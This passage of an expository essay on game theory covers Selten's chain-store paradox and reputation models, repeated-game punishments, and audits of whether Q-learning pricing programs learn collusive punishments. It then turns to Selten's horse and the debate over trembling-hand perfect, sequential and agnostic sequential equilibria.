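If the traders start with p = 1/10, everyone with four or more towns left stays out. In Selten's game, that is the first 17 traders. A weak chain can then expect 91, the same as if Selten's own plan succeeded. Even with p = 1/1000, the first 11 traders would stay out.

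Nobody enters those towns, so the chain never has to fight there. If someone did enter, even a weak chain would certainly fight in all of them except the last, where it would fight with a probability high enough to keep the trader out. Whether the threat is empty, as it was before, or credible, as it is now, depends on what the chain would gain by fighting at an off-path node. Only some doubts about the chain make its threat credible. If the traders suspected only that the chain might hate price wars even more than Selten's payoffs imply, the induction would work as before.

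Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result without a chain that enjoys fighting. Their traders give a small probability to each of two simple rules the chain may be following, always to fight or always to share. As both probabilities shrink towards zero, so does the chance that a fight happens, but the chance that a fight would deter later entrants does not. Milgrom and Roberts cite possible examples, including shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, and the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, where Maxwell House was established. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the shipping companies cut prices to deter later entrants.

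Kreps and Wilson also report Paul Milgrom's suggestion that the assumption can be weakened further. Deterrence can work even if every trader knows that the chain is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. A trader may then stay out for fear that the chain will fight her to deter the others. The induction works only if the traders all know that the chain is weak, all know that they all know it, and so on.

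### What to conclude from an unexpected concession

Subgame perfection rules out very little in this game, so these results need a stronger concept. The traders don't know which kind of chain they face, so whenever a trader moves, her information set has more than one node and no subgame can begin there. The chain knows its own type, but a subgame can't contain only part of a trader's information set, so almost none can begin at the chain's moves either. Kreps and Wilson use sequential equilibrium, which adds beliefs at every information set and requires each choice to be best given those beliefs.

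Some of these beliefs concern events with probability zero. With many towns left, even a weak chain would fight an entrant, so the traders never expect it to accommodate, and Bayes' rule does not determine what they should believe if it does. Kreps and Wilson assume that the traders would conclude that the chain is weak and never change their minds. Some other assumptions would also work, but not all. If p starts at 1/10, an accommodation has to bring it below 1/16. Otherwise the trader with four towns left would still stay out, the chain would lose nothing later by accommodating now, and its threat would fail.

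Odd beliefs can also produce odd equilibria. Suppose there are two towns and the chain is strong with probability 2/3. Kreps and Wilson describe a sequential equilibrium in which the first trader enters, the chain accommodates her even if it is strong, and the second trader stays out. This equilibrium holds because the second trader believes that a chain that had fought would be strong with probability only 1/4, so she would enter after a fight. A strong chain therefore gets 0 + 5 by accommodating the first trader and 2 + 2 by fighting her, so it accommodates.

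This belief breaks no rule of probability, because the chain never fights the first entrant in this equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson reject it as not very sensible, since a strong chain has more reason to fight than a weak one. They require "plausible" beliefs, under which an extra fight in the chain's record never makes it look weaker. Under this condition, every sequential equilibrium leads to the same behaviour on the path, except at a few borderline values of p. The prediction that the chain can deter entry depends on a judgement about what entrants should conclude if the chain fought.

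Trockel accepts that such uncertainty is often realistic, but he argues that it does not resolve the paradox for traders who know the chain's payoffs. He proposes changing the game tree in each town so that the chain secretly decides how it would respond to entry before the trader chooses. Since this decision matters only if she enters, he considers the two trees equivalent. The trader's information set now has two nodes, and she can believe that the chain has already chosen to fight. "Stay out, fight" becomes a sequential equilibrium, and over 20 towns a record of fighting can give traders a reason to expect more of it. But the chain's threat was not credible in the original tree because the chain had to respond to a shop that was already open, and the new tree removes that decision. Fighting is still weakly dominated, so even a small chance of entry would again lead the chain to accommodate.

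### The game in the laboratory

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had people play a shorter version of the game, in which one monopolist faced a series of different entrants over eight periods. A weak monopolist's best response to entry in any single period was to accommodate, while a strong monopolist's dominant strategy was to fight. Only some sessions included strong monopolists.

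Weak monopolists often fought every entrant they met in the early periods, whether or not the experimenters had included strong monopolists. Backward induction predicts no fights when there are no strong monopolists, so the fights in those sessions support Selten's hunch about how people play. They don't rule out the reputation models, because players may have suspected that some monopolists enjoyed fighting even when the experimenters had given them no reason to fight. With Selten's payoffs, the first of eight entrants would stay out if it believed the chance of facing such a monopolist was just over 1 in 256.

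However, Jung and colleagues rejected several specific predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model and also found important departures from more general sequential equilibrium models. Even the early fights are a problem for the theory if doubt is strong enough to deter early entry. A monopolist can fight only after someone enters, so those fights took place at points the theory places off the path. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people build reputations by fighting than that they do so in the way the equilibrium requires.

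Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) caution that we can learn little about real markets from the design because it simplifies the players' choices so much. A real firm sets prices rather than just choosing between fighting and accommodating. They also mention a classroom experiment with a richer market, in which the established firms only sometimes achieved a monopoly. *Hunting Unicorns?* reports experiments in which the threat of price cuts after entry did discourage newcomers and allowed established firms to charge monopoly prices. The reduced prices were still above cost, though, so carrying out the threat may have been much cheaper than fighting in Selten's game.

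## Pricing programs: punishments seen only when a price cut is forced

Selten's induction starts from the last town, where the chain has nobody left to deter. Two shops that expect to compete indefinitely have no last period, so a threat between them can be credible even if both are certain of the payoffs. Suppose each shop sets a high or a low price every week, and the weekly profits form a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperating. Each shop earns 2 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one shop charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. In a single week, both would charge the low price.

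A strategy called grim trigger can keep prices high. A shop that follows it charges the high price until somebody charges the low one, and after that it charges the low price forever. If both shops follow it, neither ever cuts its price, so the punishment stays off the path.

Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of earning 1 next week. A shop that keeps its price high earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ). If it cuts, it earns 3 this week and 1 in every later week, which is worth 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cutting does not pay if

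2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ,

so δ must be at least 1/2. For a deviation profit D, a collusive profit C and a competitive profit N, the condition is

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

With profits of 3, 2 and 1, δ must be at least (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2. Neither shop earns D or N while prices stay high, but both profits affect whether prices stay high. If each shop earned 1.5 instead of 1 when both charged low prices, the punishment would be milder and δ would have to be at least 2/3.

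The threat is credible because a shop that expects its rival to charge the low price forever does best by charging it too. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with showing that sufficiently patient firms can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a one-period equilibrium by threatening to switch to that equilibrium.

### Checking deviations one at a time

A shop could depart from grim trigger in infinitely many ways, for instance by cutting its price every third week. Under the one-shot deviation principle, it is enough to check departures in which a shop deviates from its strategy at a single point and then goes back to following it. If no such departure would raise a shop's profit after any history, no other departure would either, and the strategies are subgame perfect. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, uses the principle as the test for subgame perfection.

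"After any history" includes histories that cannot occur if the shops follow their strategies. With grim trigger, there are two kinds of history to check. If nobody has cut the price, the condition above applies. If somebody has, a shop that charges the high price for a week gets 0 instead of 1 and doesn't affect later play, so it has no reason to raise its price.

Punishing is easy here because charging the low price is already the best reply to a rival who charges it. A harsher punishment would deter more, but it would also hurt the shop that carries it out. Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) therefore treats a strategy profile as an initial path plus punishments for leaving that path or a punishment already under way. His optimal penal codes use the worst punishments that players would still be willing to carry out.

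Suppose the shops can also sell below cost. If both do, each loses 1, and a shop that refuses while its rival sells below cost gets no customers and earns 0. The shops agree that after any departure, both will sell below cost for one week and then return to high prices. If either refuses to take part, the punishment starts again. Cutting the price gains a shop 1 this week (3 instead of 2) and costs it 3 next week (−1 instead of 2). Refusing to punish also gains 1 this week (0 instead of −1) and costs 3 next week (−1 instead of 2). Neither departure is profitable if 3δ ≥ 1, so the shops can keep prices high with a δ of only 1/3, while grim trigger needs 1/2.

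### Two programs that learned to charge high prices

Firms increasingly leave pricing to software, and *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) started a debate about whether programs can learn such strategies without instructions. In its simulated market, two firms sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit. If they competed only once, each would charge about 1.47, while a price of about 1.93 would maximise their joint profit. The programs could choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

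Each firm used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each pair of prices the firms may have charged last period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After charging price a in situation s and earning π, the program updates that one cell:

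new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ was 0.95. The program usually charges the price with the highest Q but sometimes tries a random one, less often as time passes. The programs did not communicate and started with no information about the market.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per setting. In each session, the programs played until neither had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. They measured the profit gain, (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π̄ is the average final profit, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. The gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across the settings they tried, and 85 per cent in their main experiment.

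High prices alone do not prove collusion, because programs may have failed to learn that a cut would pay. In an earlier study, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory or no concern for the future. Punishments could not have deterred those programs. Calvano and colleagues found the opposite. Without memory, their programs earned little more than the competitive profit, and the profit gain fell to 16 per cent when the programs gave future profits little weight (δ = 0.35).

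The researchers could also look for the punishments directly, because a program's table gives the price it would charge in all 225 situations, including those never reached in play. After learning had finished, they forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period, then let both follow their tables. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with about 1.54, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

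After one program was forced to make a small price cut, both went on to charge even less than the cut price. Calvano and colleagues argued that this would not happen if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. They never saw grim trigger, and they attributed this to the programs' random experiments, since under grim trigger one stray low price would have trapped both programs in a price war. In about half the sessions, each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's on the path. The pairs were very rarely subgame perfect, however, so their punishments did not fully meet the standard that Abreu's strategies do.

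### The same pattern without an equilibrium

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, constructed two strategies that produce the same price pattern after a forced cut but are not in equilibrium. Their firms can charge only the competitive price (low) or the monopoly price (high), and react to last period's prices as follows.

| Last period | Firm 1 charges | Firm 2 charges |
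|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Only Firm 1 low | Low | Low |
| Only Firm 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If someone forces Firm 1 to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. With the profits from Calvano and colleagues' market, the cut costs Firm 1 money whenever the discount factor δ is above about 0.27. But if Firm 2 charged the low price in every period, Firm 1 would keep its own price high, and Firm 2 would earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. Charging the high price is therefore not Firm 2's best reply. Forcing Firm 2 to cut its price would have revealed this, because Firm 1 would not have responded.

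den Boer and colleagues also ran Q-learning programs in this two-price market. In 41 per cent of runs both programs ended up with "win-stay, lose-shift", which charges the high price if last period's prices were the same and the low price if they differed. This is an equilibrium with a real punishment. Another 2.4 per cent ended in grim trigger. About 53 per cent ended in pairs of strategies that were not in equilibrium at all, yet both firms charged the high price about three quarters of the time overall. Some of the high prices therefore had no equilibrium punishment behind them.

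The learning rule is another possible explanation for high prices. Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price the program charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also updated their estimates for the other prices, using the profits those prices would have brought.

The programs also take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, while at a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1 per cent of its discounted total. The later, published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. It adds that the firms would have to adopt the same program, with the same settings, at the same moment, which suggests an explicit agreement.

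### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) check the punishments in the most detail, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano and colleagues' market for two million periods each, then froze the tables so that later play could not change them. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Forced cuts produced the familiar pattern. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both prices recovered in 1,006.

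They then ran five tests of whether this pattern was a punishment:

- They forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier in the same market.
- They matched each program with an opponent that played grim trigger and started with a high price. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it and set off a permanent price war.
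- They compared each program's reactions to its rival's price with the most profitable one-period reactions. The average correlation was only 0.18, and it ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.
- They traced where prices went from all 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same resting point or cycle.
- They wrote two punishing strategies by hand, one forgiving and one permanent. Both fitted into a table of the same size, so the programs could in principle have learned them.

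Some of these results are weaker evidence against punishment than others. The first test does not rule out Abreu's strategies, which punish any departure from the path, including a higher price. The fourth does not rule out punishment either, because two firms playing win-stay, lose-shift return to high prices from every situation, and their punishments are genuine. Calvano and colleagues had themselves found that 92 per cent of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from every situation, and had interpreted this as a robust return to cooperation. The fourth test does show that the recovery in prices is not evidence of punishment, because prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

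The calculation of what a cheater could earn is more damaging. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a forced one-period cut is unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But once one program's table is frozen, the other faces a fixed problem with 225 situations, so they could compute its best plan exactly. That plan earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the program's own strategy. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more.

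The one-shot deviation principle explains how both findings can hold. After a forced cut, the cheater goes back to its own table, which may set poor prices in situations it has rarely met. A cheater with a better plan for those situations can profit from the same cut. This is why the principle requires single departures to be unprofitable after every history. Forcing a cut from the long-run prices tests only the histories on the path.

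This conflicts with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half their sessions ended in equilibrium on the path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier calculation as covering only one-step departures, which would account for the difference. Training length also explains part of the gap. When they retrained five pairs using the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent instead of 17.5. Five pairs are too few to show how large the gain would typically be.

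They attribute the high prices to the gradual decline in random experiments. As the experiments become rarer, each program keeps visiting the same few situations, and its estimates for the others rest on a few trials or on their starting values. It keeps charging a high price because it never tries the plan that would earn more. With 200 possible prices instead of 15 and the same amount of training, prices settled less than a quarter of the way to the monopoly level.

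The strategy each program learns also seems to be specific to the partner it trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs and switched learning off, prices fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had earlier re-paired programs but left learning on. The profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, but the new pairs recovered much of it in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

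### Faster programs and staggered prices

Q-learning is slow and primitive by current standards, so the audit may not apply to better programs. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, a method whose neural networks use the profit from one price to learn about nearby prices too. In 100 runs of the same kind of market, these programs reached prices above the competitive level within 50,000 periods, which is still about six years if a period lasts an hour. They gained only about 30 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly.

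Frick froze the programs, forced each in turn to undercut its rival for one period, and found that the cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the tests. In those cases the rival typically cut its price for one period, and the two programs then matched each other's price increases until they were back where they had started. In one run that Frick mapped in full, the programs returned to high prices after a small cut, but a large cut left both near the competitive price permanently.

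The 36 per cent figure alone does not show that the programs had learned to punish, because 41 per cent of forced cuts already failed to pay after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. It is also only an upper limit on the share of programs playing a best reply, because Frick, unlike Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, did not compute the best possible plan. Of the cuts that failed, 83 per cent still failed when repeated for five periods, which is a stronger test but not a complete one. However, most of the profitable cuts gained only hundredths of a per cent when averaged over 100 periods, so Frick's programs had little to gain from abandoning their prices even where punishment was too weak to make a cut unprofitable.

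All these programs set their prices at the same moment, which real shops seldom do. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learning programs change prices at random times and varied the probability q that both would change them at once. Programs without memory earned well above the competitive profit when q was high, but roughly the competitive profit when q was 0.

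Such programs cannot punish, since they have no information about what their rival did. They reach high prices because, when both charge low prices, their estimates of what the low price earns fall together until both switch to the high one. The high price is then profitable for each because the other has switched too. If only one program can change its price, it raises its price alone, earns little and goes back down.

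For programs with memory, what they could see mattered more. Programs that saw the rival's current price kept charging high prices even when q was 0, while those that saw only the rival's average price since their own last change did so only when q was high. Conjeaud and colleagues looked for punishments by testing whether a clustering method could distinguish trained programs' reactions to price cuts from those of untrained programs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that trained pairs recover faster than random ones after any disturbance, so a difference between the two groups does not show that the trained programs punish.

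### What observed prices can show

The shops with weekly profits of 2 would leave the same record whether both followed grim trigger or both charged the high price whatever happened. A price cut would start a permanent price war in the first case, but in the second it would earn the cheater an extra 1 every week, unpunished. The record contains no cuts, so it cannot show which strategy the shops were following.

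Price data can still show that margins are high and when they rose. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations increased by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted pricing software, but did not change significantly when a station adopted it alone. This suggests that interaction between the programs raised prices, but it doesn't show whether threats of punishment were involved. Even a rival's response to a price cut may be ambiguous. The cut may reflect lower costs, as Calvano and colleagues point out, and the response of den Boer's two firms to one firm's cut looks just like an equilibrium punishment.

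This distinction affects which remedies would work. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to a program's learning rule so that collusion sustained by threats is no longer a stable result of learning. If the audit is right that high prices under Q-learning do not depend on such threats, removing the threats might not reduce prices. Separating the programs would lower prices, although the programs may learn to raise them again with new partners.

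Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulated market, which they cannot do with human managers. An authority would have to force price cuts on each firm and also work out the most profitable plan against its rival, because testing only one-period cuts can miss a plan that gains more. It would need both firms' programs, because if it tested one against an unfamiliar program, prices could fall close to the competitive level before it had forced any cut.

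## Selten's three-player game: what to believe at a point no one expected to reach

The pricing programs could see both firms' prices, so each knew who had undercut whom. In Selten's horse, a game named after the shape of its tree, one player learns that one of the other two has left the expected path, but not which one. Selten published the game in 1975 in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He had earlier called subgame perfect equilibria "perfect", but by 1975 he thought the name premature, because the concept left problems in parts of the game that play never reaches.

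The players are Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann goes down or across. If she goes across, Bob goes down or across. If both go across, the game ends. If either goes down, Carol chooses left or right without knowing who went down.

| Ann | Bob | Carol | Payoffs (Ann, Bob, Carol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Does not move | Left | 3, 2, 2 |
| Down | Does not move | Right | 0, 0, 0 |
| Across | Down | Left | 4, 4, 0 |
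| Across | Down | Right | 0, 0, 1 |
| Across | Across | Does not move | 1, 1, 1 |

Carol wants to choose left if Ann went down and right if Bob did. Ann and Bob want her to choose left in either case.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

Bob knows where he is when he moves, but no subgame can start at his node, because that subgame would contain only one of the two nodes in Carol's information set. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

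The Nash equilibria fall into two families:

- **Down–left.** Ann goes down and Carol chooses left, so Ann gets 3. Bob never moves, but he plans to go across with some probability c. If Ann went across instead, she would get c + 4(1 − c) = 4 − 3c, which is no more than 3 as long as c is at least 1/3.
- **Across–across.** Ann and Bob both go across and everyone gets 1. Carol never moves, but she would choose left with some probability q. Bob would get 4q by going down, which is no more than 1 as long as q is at most 1/4. Ann would get only 3q by going down.

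Selten objected to the down–left equilibria because Bob would not want to carry out his plan if he had to move. Suppose Ann goes across. Bob now knows that she has departed from the equilibrium, but Carol doesn't. If he goes down, Carol will see only that somebody has gone down, which is what she expected, and she will choose left. Bob would get 4 by going down and 1 by going across, so he would go down. Ann would foresee this and go across to get 4 herself.

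Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten's Horse*, think this demands too much rationality at a point where nobody's plan is an empty threat. All the players know that "across, down, left" cannot be an equilibrium, because Carol would choose right if she expected it. They prefer a theory in which players act as though later players could see their moves. Ann then goes down, Carol responds with left, and Bob's plan is irrelevant. However, Bob can profit from "across, down, left" even though it isn't an equilibrium, as long as Carol believes that Ann went down. Carol holds that belief in the equilibrium Sadanand and Tsakas defend.

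Experiments give some support to both sides. In *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025), participants chose in each round how often to make each move over 100 automatic plays. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups for 50 rounds, 37 per cent of plays ended with Ann going down and Carol going left, and only 17 per cent with both Ann and Bob going across. In groups that stayed together for up to 230 rounds, down–left rose to 73 per cent and across–across fell to 10 per cent. Sadanand and Tsakas also found that down–left was the most common outcome, although they had accidentally set Bob's payoff for it at 3 instead of 2, which doesn't affect the predictions.

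Yet the participants in Bob's position behaved much as Selten said they would. Their most common plan was always to go down, and more than half the plans they chose had them going across less than a third of the time, too rarely to support the down–left equilibrium. Neugebauer and colleagues point out that Ann can exploit this by going across half the time. If Bob always goes down and Carol always chooses left, Ann then averages 3.5, more than in any equilibrium. Carol averages 1 and would average only 0.5 if she switched to right. Because the participants played repeatedly, we can infer little from these results about what Ann should do if she plays once.

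### Where Carol's belief comes from

The across–across equilibria depend on what Carol would do if somebody went down. Let b be the probability she would then assign to it having been Ann. Her expected payoff is 2b from left and 1 − b from right, so she is willing to choose right only if b is at most 1/3. If b is exactly 1/3, she is indifferent and can also mix the two.

Bayes' rule cannot supply b, because in equilibrium neither Ann nor Bob ever goes down and the formula gives 0 / 0. Selten's solution was to let hands tremble. Suppose Ann goes down by mistake with a small probability ε, and Bob, if he gets to move, does so with a small probability δ. Play reaches Carol through Ann with probability ε and through Bob with probability (1 − ε)δ, so

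b = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)δ).

As both probabilities shrink towards zero, so does the chance that Carol moves, but b approaches 1 / (1 + k), where k is how many times likelier Bob's mistake is than Ann's. If Bob's mistake is nine times as likely, b is 1/10 and Carol chooses right. If the two are equally likely, b is about 1/2 and she prefers left. Right is her best choice only if Bob's mistake is at least about twice as likely as Ann's.

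Selten defined a perfect equilibrium, now often called trembling-hand perfect, using perturbed games. In a perturbed game, every player must make every available move with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of at least one sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities go to zero. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

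No down–left equilibrium is perfect. In a perturbed game Ann sometimes goes across by mistake, so Bob's plan affects his payoff. If Carol nearly always chooses left, Bob will go down as often as he can, and Ann then does better by going across than down.

All the across–across equilibria are perfect, but not all of them can come from the same trembles. Suppose every move has the same minimum probability ε. Carol can't nearly always choose right, because Bob would then go down only by mistake, b would be about 1/2, and she would prefer left. She can't nearly always choose left either, because Bob would then go down on purpose. In the only equilibrium of this perturbed game, Carol chooses left a quarter of the time, which makes Bob indifferent, and Bob goes down with probability about 2ε, which makes b equal to 1/3 and Carol indifferent. As ε goes to zero, Ann and Bob still go across in the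 limit, but Carol would still choose left a quarter of the time, so the theory no longer predicts that she would be sure to choose right.

### Sequential equilibrium

The sequential equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson used for the chain store also relies on trembles. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, defined a solution as an assessment (σ, μ), which consists of the strategies σ and a system of beliefs μ giving the probability of each node in every information set. It is a sequential equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

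1. **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, the player's strategy is best from there on, given his beliefs and the others' strategies.
2. **Consistency.** There is a sequence of strategy profiles σ₁, σ₂, … that give every move positive probability and converge to σ, and the beliefs Bayes' rule derives from them converge to μ.

The first condition alone rules out the down–left equilibria. Bob's information set has a single node, so he needs no belief about the past, and going across is not his best choice when Carol would choose left. The second condition does not restrict Carol's belief b, because we can give b any value from 0 to 1 by choosing the ratio of the two mistake probabilities.

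Consistency restricts beliefs more in other games. In an example from a textbook by Bonanno (2015), the first player is supposed to end the game but can instead let the second player choose between d and e. The second player is supposed to choose d. A third player then moves without knowing which was chosen. Consistency does not let him be certain that it was e, because reaching that point takes two mistakes, while reaching d takes only the first player's. As the trembles vanish, the probability of two mistakes relative to one goes to zero. Consistency also requires players to base their beliefs on the same trembles, so if Bob thinks two of Ann's possible mistakes are equally likely, Carol cannot think one is twice as likely as the other. A weaker concept in the same textbook allows any belief at unreached points, and some of its equilibria are not even subgame perfect.

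Selten's perfect equilibrium is slightly more demanding than sequential equilibrium, because each player's strategy must be best while the others are still trembling. Sequential equilibrium uses trembles only to generate beliefs. In Trockel's version of the market-entry game, for example, "stay out, fight" is sequential but not perfect, because fighting is weakly dominated. Such cases depend on ties between payoffs. Pimienta and Shen report in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* that the two concepts coincide in generic games, meaning for almost all choices of payoffs.

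### Beliefs chosen to fit the answer

Kreps and Wilson admitted to "some doubts of our own" about how to define consistency, and Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein later called it "a rather opaque technical assumption". Consistency is also hard to apply, because to show that an assessment is inconsistent, one must prove that no sequence of trembles would produce it.

A more basic objection is that the theorist can start with the answer and look for beliefs that support it. To make Carol choose right, we assume that Bob slips at least twice as often as Ann, although nothing in the rules or payoffs gives a reason to think he slips more. Milchtaich calls such beliefs largely arbitrary, unlike strategies, which must at least be best choices.

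One of his examples shows how strongly such beliefs can affect the outcome. A dollar bill is in a blue or a yellow box, with equal probability. A seller knows which box and offers to tell a buyer for a price. The buyer can pay, or refuse and open one box. Guessing is worth 50 cents to him on average, so he would gain from paying any lower price. The seller may nevertheless be unable to get more than 10 cents. The buyer accepts that price, but he takes any other price as a sign that the money is in the blue box, so he refuses and opens it. Asking 40 cents would therefore bring the seller nothing. In the same way, any price from 0 to 50 cents can be the result under perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This standard solution concept, like sequential equilibrium, requires players to make the best choices given their beliefs, but it is usually less strict about which beliefs it allows.

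The objection matters less in Selten's own game. As the equal trembles showed, Ann and Bob go across regardless of which of them is more likely to slip, and the ratio of their chances of slipping affects only how Carol would respond. In the box game, by contrast, the arbitrary belief determines how much money changes hands.

### One conjecture about the past, or several

One might hope to base beliefs on something more natural than trembles. If Carol gets to move, she has to give up the idea that Ann and Bob always go across. She might suppose that Ann goes down one time in five and that Bob, when he gets to move, goes down half the time. Play would then reach Carol through Ann with probability 1/5 and through Bob with probability 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5, so b would be 1/3. Kreps and Wilson called beliefs structurally consistent if a single alternative conjecture about the players' strategies could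 explain them in this way, and they claimed that all consistent beliefs were structurally consistent.

Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, refuted the claim with an example, correcting Kreps's own earlier work. They also found that even where a suitable conjecture exists, it can contradict the rest of the solution. In one of their games, which Milchtaich analyses, chance decides whether the players move in the order Ann, Bob, Carol or Carol, Bob, Ann, and nobody knows the order. Ann and Carol can each quit or proceed, and in every Nash equilibrium both quit, so Bob never moves. These equilibria depend on Bob responding in a way that makes sense only if he thinks either of them could well have proceeded. The only single conjecture that gives him this belief is that both sometimes proceed. But then whoever moves after him will also sometimes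 proceed, while sequential rationality requires him to choose as though that player will quit.

The contradiction disappears if Bob can be unsure between two conjectures, one that only Ann proceeds and one that only Carol does. His beliefs about Ann and Carol are then correlated, because if one of them proceeded, that is evidence that the other would not have. Rare mistakes produce this pattern because two mistakes together are far less likely than one.

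Kreps and Ramey warn that once we allow this correlation, other kinds seem just as reasonable, including some that consistency forbids. Milchtaich's paper gives an example in which four players are all supposed to go right, and a fifth learns that exactly two went left. Consistency does not let him believe that the two were equally likely to be the first and second players or the third and fourth, and could not have been any other pair. If those pairs were married couples, that belief would be sensible.

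### Ranking what might have happened

Bonanno derives beliefs from a ranking of histories instead of from vanishing trembles. He builds on the AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. In this theory, a person who learns something he had ruled out should turn to the most plausible of the remaining possibilities.

The ranking, called a plausibility order, covers every history, meaning every sequence of moves from the start of the game. Adding a move never makes a history more plausible. At each information set, at least one move leaves plausibility unchanged, and the same moves do so at every node in the set. An assessment is AGM-consistent if some such ranking fits it in two ways:

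- The strategies give positive probability to exactly those moves that leave plausibility unchanged.
- The beliefs at each information set give positive probability to exactly the most plausible nodes in it.

In Bonanno's version, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium is an assessment that is AGM-consistent, is sequentially rational, and follows Bayes' rule where the rule applies. Like Kreps and Wilson's condition, Bonanno's excludes the story with two mistakes. The second player's choice of d leaves plausibility unchanged and the choice of e lowers it, so the history ending in e cannot be among the most plausible.

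In Selten's game, the histories "Ann down" and "Ann across, Bob down" are both less plausible than the equilibrium path, but either could rank above the other. If Bob's move down is more plausible than Ann's, Carol is sure that he made it and chooses right. If Ann's move down is more plausible, Carol chooses left and the across–across equilibrium fails. If the two are equally plausible, Carol must give some probability to each, but the ranking doesn't determine how much. The equilibrium then survives only if we add the assumption that b, the probability she gives to Ann's move down, is at most 1/3.

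This makes the theorist's assumptions easier to see and check. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds such equilibria in two-player games, and proves it correct when one player's gain is the other's loss. But ranking Bob's slip as more plausible than Ann's is still an assumption, and the game gives no more reason for it than for the 2:1 ratio of trembles.

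### Best under every consistent belief

Milchtaich proposes the agnostic sequential equilibrium, which avoids choosing among beliefs by requiring each player's strategy to be best under every belief consistent with the equilibrium. A sequential equilibrium requires this for only one such belief. In the agnostic version, an action may be ruled out only if some other action does at least as well under every one of these beliefs.

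He tests a strategy against the simplest explanations of how play could have reached an information set, those that assume no unnecessary deviations. He proves that every consistent belief is a weighted average of the beliefs these explanations give, so a strategy that is best under each of them is best under all consistent beliefs. The simplest explanations also never imply that somebody will deviate later, which avoids Kreps and Ramey's contradiction.

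The drawback is that an agnostic sequential equilibrium may not exist, and Selten's game has none. The two simplest explanations for Carol getting to move are that Ann went down and that Bob did. Left is better for Carol under the first and right under the second. No mixture is best under both, so all the across–across equilibria fail. The down–left equilibria fail too because, whatever anyone believes, Bob's plan is not his best choice.

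A game can have no agnostic sequential equilibrium even when its outcome is obvious. In one of Milchtaich's examples, the first player has a strictly dominant option that ends the game, so he will certainly take it. The second player never gets to move, but the game still has no such equilibrium because neither of her possible responses is best under all beliefs.

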